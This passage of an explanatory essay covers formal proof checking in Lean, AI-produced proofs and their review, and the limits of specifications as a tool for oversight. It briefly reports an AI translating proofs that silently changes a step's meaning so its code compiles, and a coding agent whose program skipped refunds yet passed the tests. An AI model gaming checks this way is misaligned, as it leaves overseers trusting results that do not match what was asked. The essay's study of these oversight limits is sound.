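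Rating agencies could all be wrong together because they used similar models. The kernels share Lean's logic, but different people wrote them in several programming languages, so they are less likely to share a programming mistake. One of them, con-leche, also comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains that Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. That proof does not cover the compiler and other software that con-leche needs to run, so the developers made a second version in another programming language, Rust, which is unlikely to have the same fault if that software has one.

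Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof himself. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that every file compiled and passed Lean's kernel, and that a second kernel accepted all 1.48 million definitions and results on which the proof depends. The proof used only the three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, so an AI from the company behind the proof helped to check it. But the kernels determined whether the proof passed, and he published his scripts so that others could repeat the work.

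On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted the shortened version, also written with Claude. It proves the same statements in less than 1/200 of the length, and six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run.

None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. A few days after the release, according to Maier, nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but it still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. Alpöge would probably have failed a comprehension audit of his own proof, but the theorem would have been just as certain. Mathematicians can use the theorem now, but those who want to reuse the proof's methods will have to wait for a better explanation.

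### The Yang–Mills committee

Deciding whether a statement is the right one sometimes takes a group of experts. In October 2026, OpenAI presented a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that physicists' equations for the carriers of the strong nuclear force describe a mathematically consistent theory. Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined it.

The committee concentrated on whether the definitions and the theorem matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), its statement of 25 November, reports that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. A kernel could not have detected this problem, because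 the weaker theorem was also true and correctly proved.

The committee also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. A proof checker cannot detect this either, because it has no information about where an idea came from, and the theorem is equally valid either way. Nor does it show whether a result is new, important or useful. People had to judge these things for the Riemann proof too, but most of the judgments were easy because the problem was famous and its statement was agreed.

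The experts' review took weeks, and it caused controversy because the committee kept the material private during that time. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay would be useful, so that a proof is published with an account of what it establishes. But they accept that the physics community should decide on such a policy, and they released the rest of OpenAI's material without waiting to assess it.

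### When the code proves something else

Few results get this much attention. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems had code, and for about 38 of them the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw that a paper came with checked code could easily assume that it did.

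Code can also prove the right theorem by a different route from the paper's. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An AI whose only goal is code that compiles can change the meaning of a step it cannot otherwise translate. They also show that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than problems no computer program can solve in general. People resolve many ordinary ambiguities well enough, but a developer cannot expect software to guarantee a faithful translation.

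Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that de Moura considers mistakes in the statement serious but is less worried about differences in the argument. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true even if the paper's argument contains a gap, though the paper would still mislead someone who wants to learn from it.

### Programs that come with proofs

A program can also come with a proof that it meets a specification, an exact statement of what it should do. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every input, not just those somebody tries. Con-leche is a good example because its specification captures most of what people want from a proof checker, and it is fast enough for practical use, checking all of Mathlib in under two minutes.

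The tools for this are developing quickly. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, began work on a new framework for verifying software in December 2025. In early 2026, a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, into Lean and proved a theorem about it. The theorem, which de Moura presented in *Lean* (2026), amounts to

decompress(compress(data)) = data, if the data is smaller than 1 GiB

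The theorem guarantees that compression never damages a file below that size. But it does not guarantee that compression makes files smaller, which is its purpose, or that other programs can open the compressed files. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the theorem. The AI's version also passed zlib's ordinary tests, so it was probably a good translation, but the proof alone could not show this.

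Even experts can describe a theorem too broadly. In an earlier talk, de Moura said the AI had proved the code correct "for every possible input", although the theorem only covers inputs up to a certain size. An overseer who relied on that description and used the program for very large files would have no guarantee that it worked.

A specification can also omit the same requirement as the tests. In the experiment with coding agents, a program that ignored refunds passed the supplied tests. If its specification had also left out refunds, somebody could have proved that the faulty program met the specification.

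### Work without an exact specification

Most of the work that overseers judge has no exact definition of success. Nobody has a formula for whether an investment suits a household, whether a research summary is misleading, or whether an AI model secretly pursues aims of its own. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the hard part was knowing which branches the user meant.

An exact rule can also be a bad one. A bank could prove that its software calculates the Basel I capital ratio correctly for every possible balance sheet. The mortgage lender in the earlier example would still meet the minimum with very little capital for its size. A better rule might need so many conditions that people could no longer judge it, just as few people can judge a statement that needs 10,000 lines of definitions.

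Overseers can still use proofs for the parts of a task whose requirements can be stated exactly. A company might not be able to specify what makes a good purchase, but it could require proof that its payment software never pays the same invoice twice. Its staff would then have more time to judge whether the purchases were worth making.
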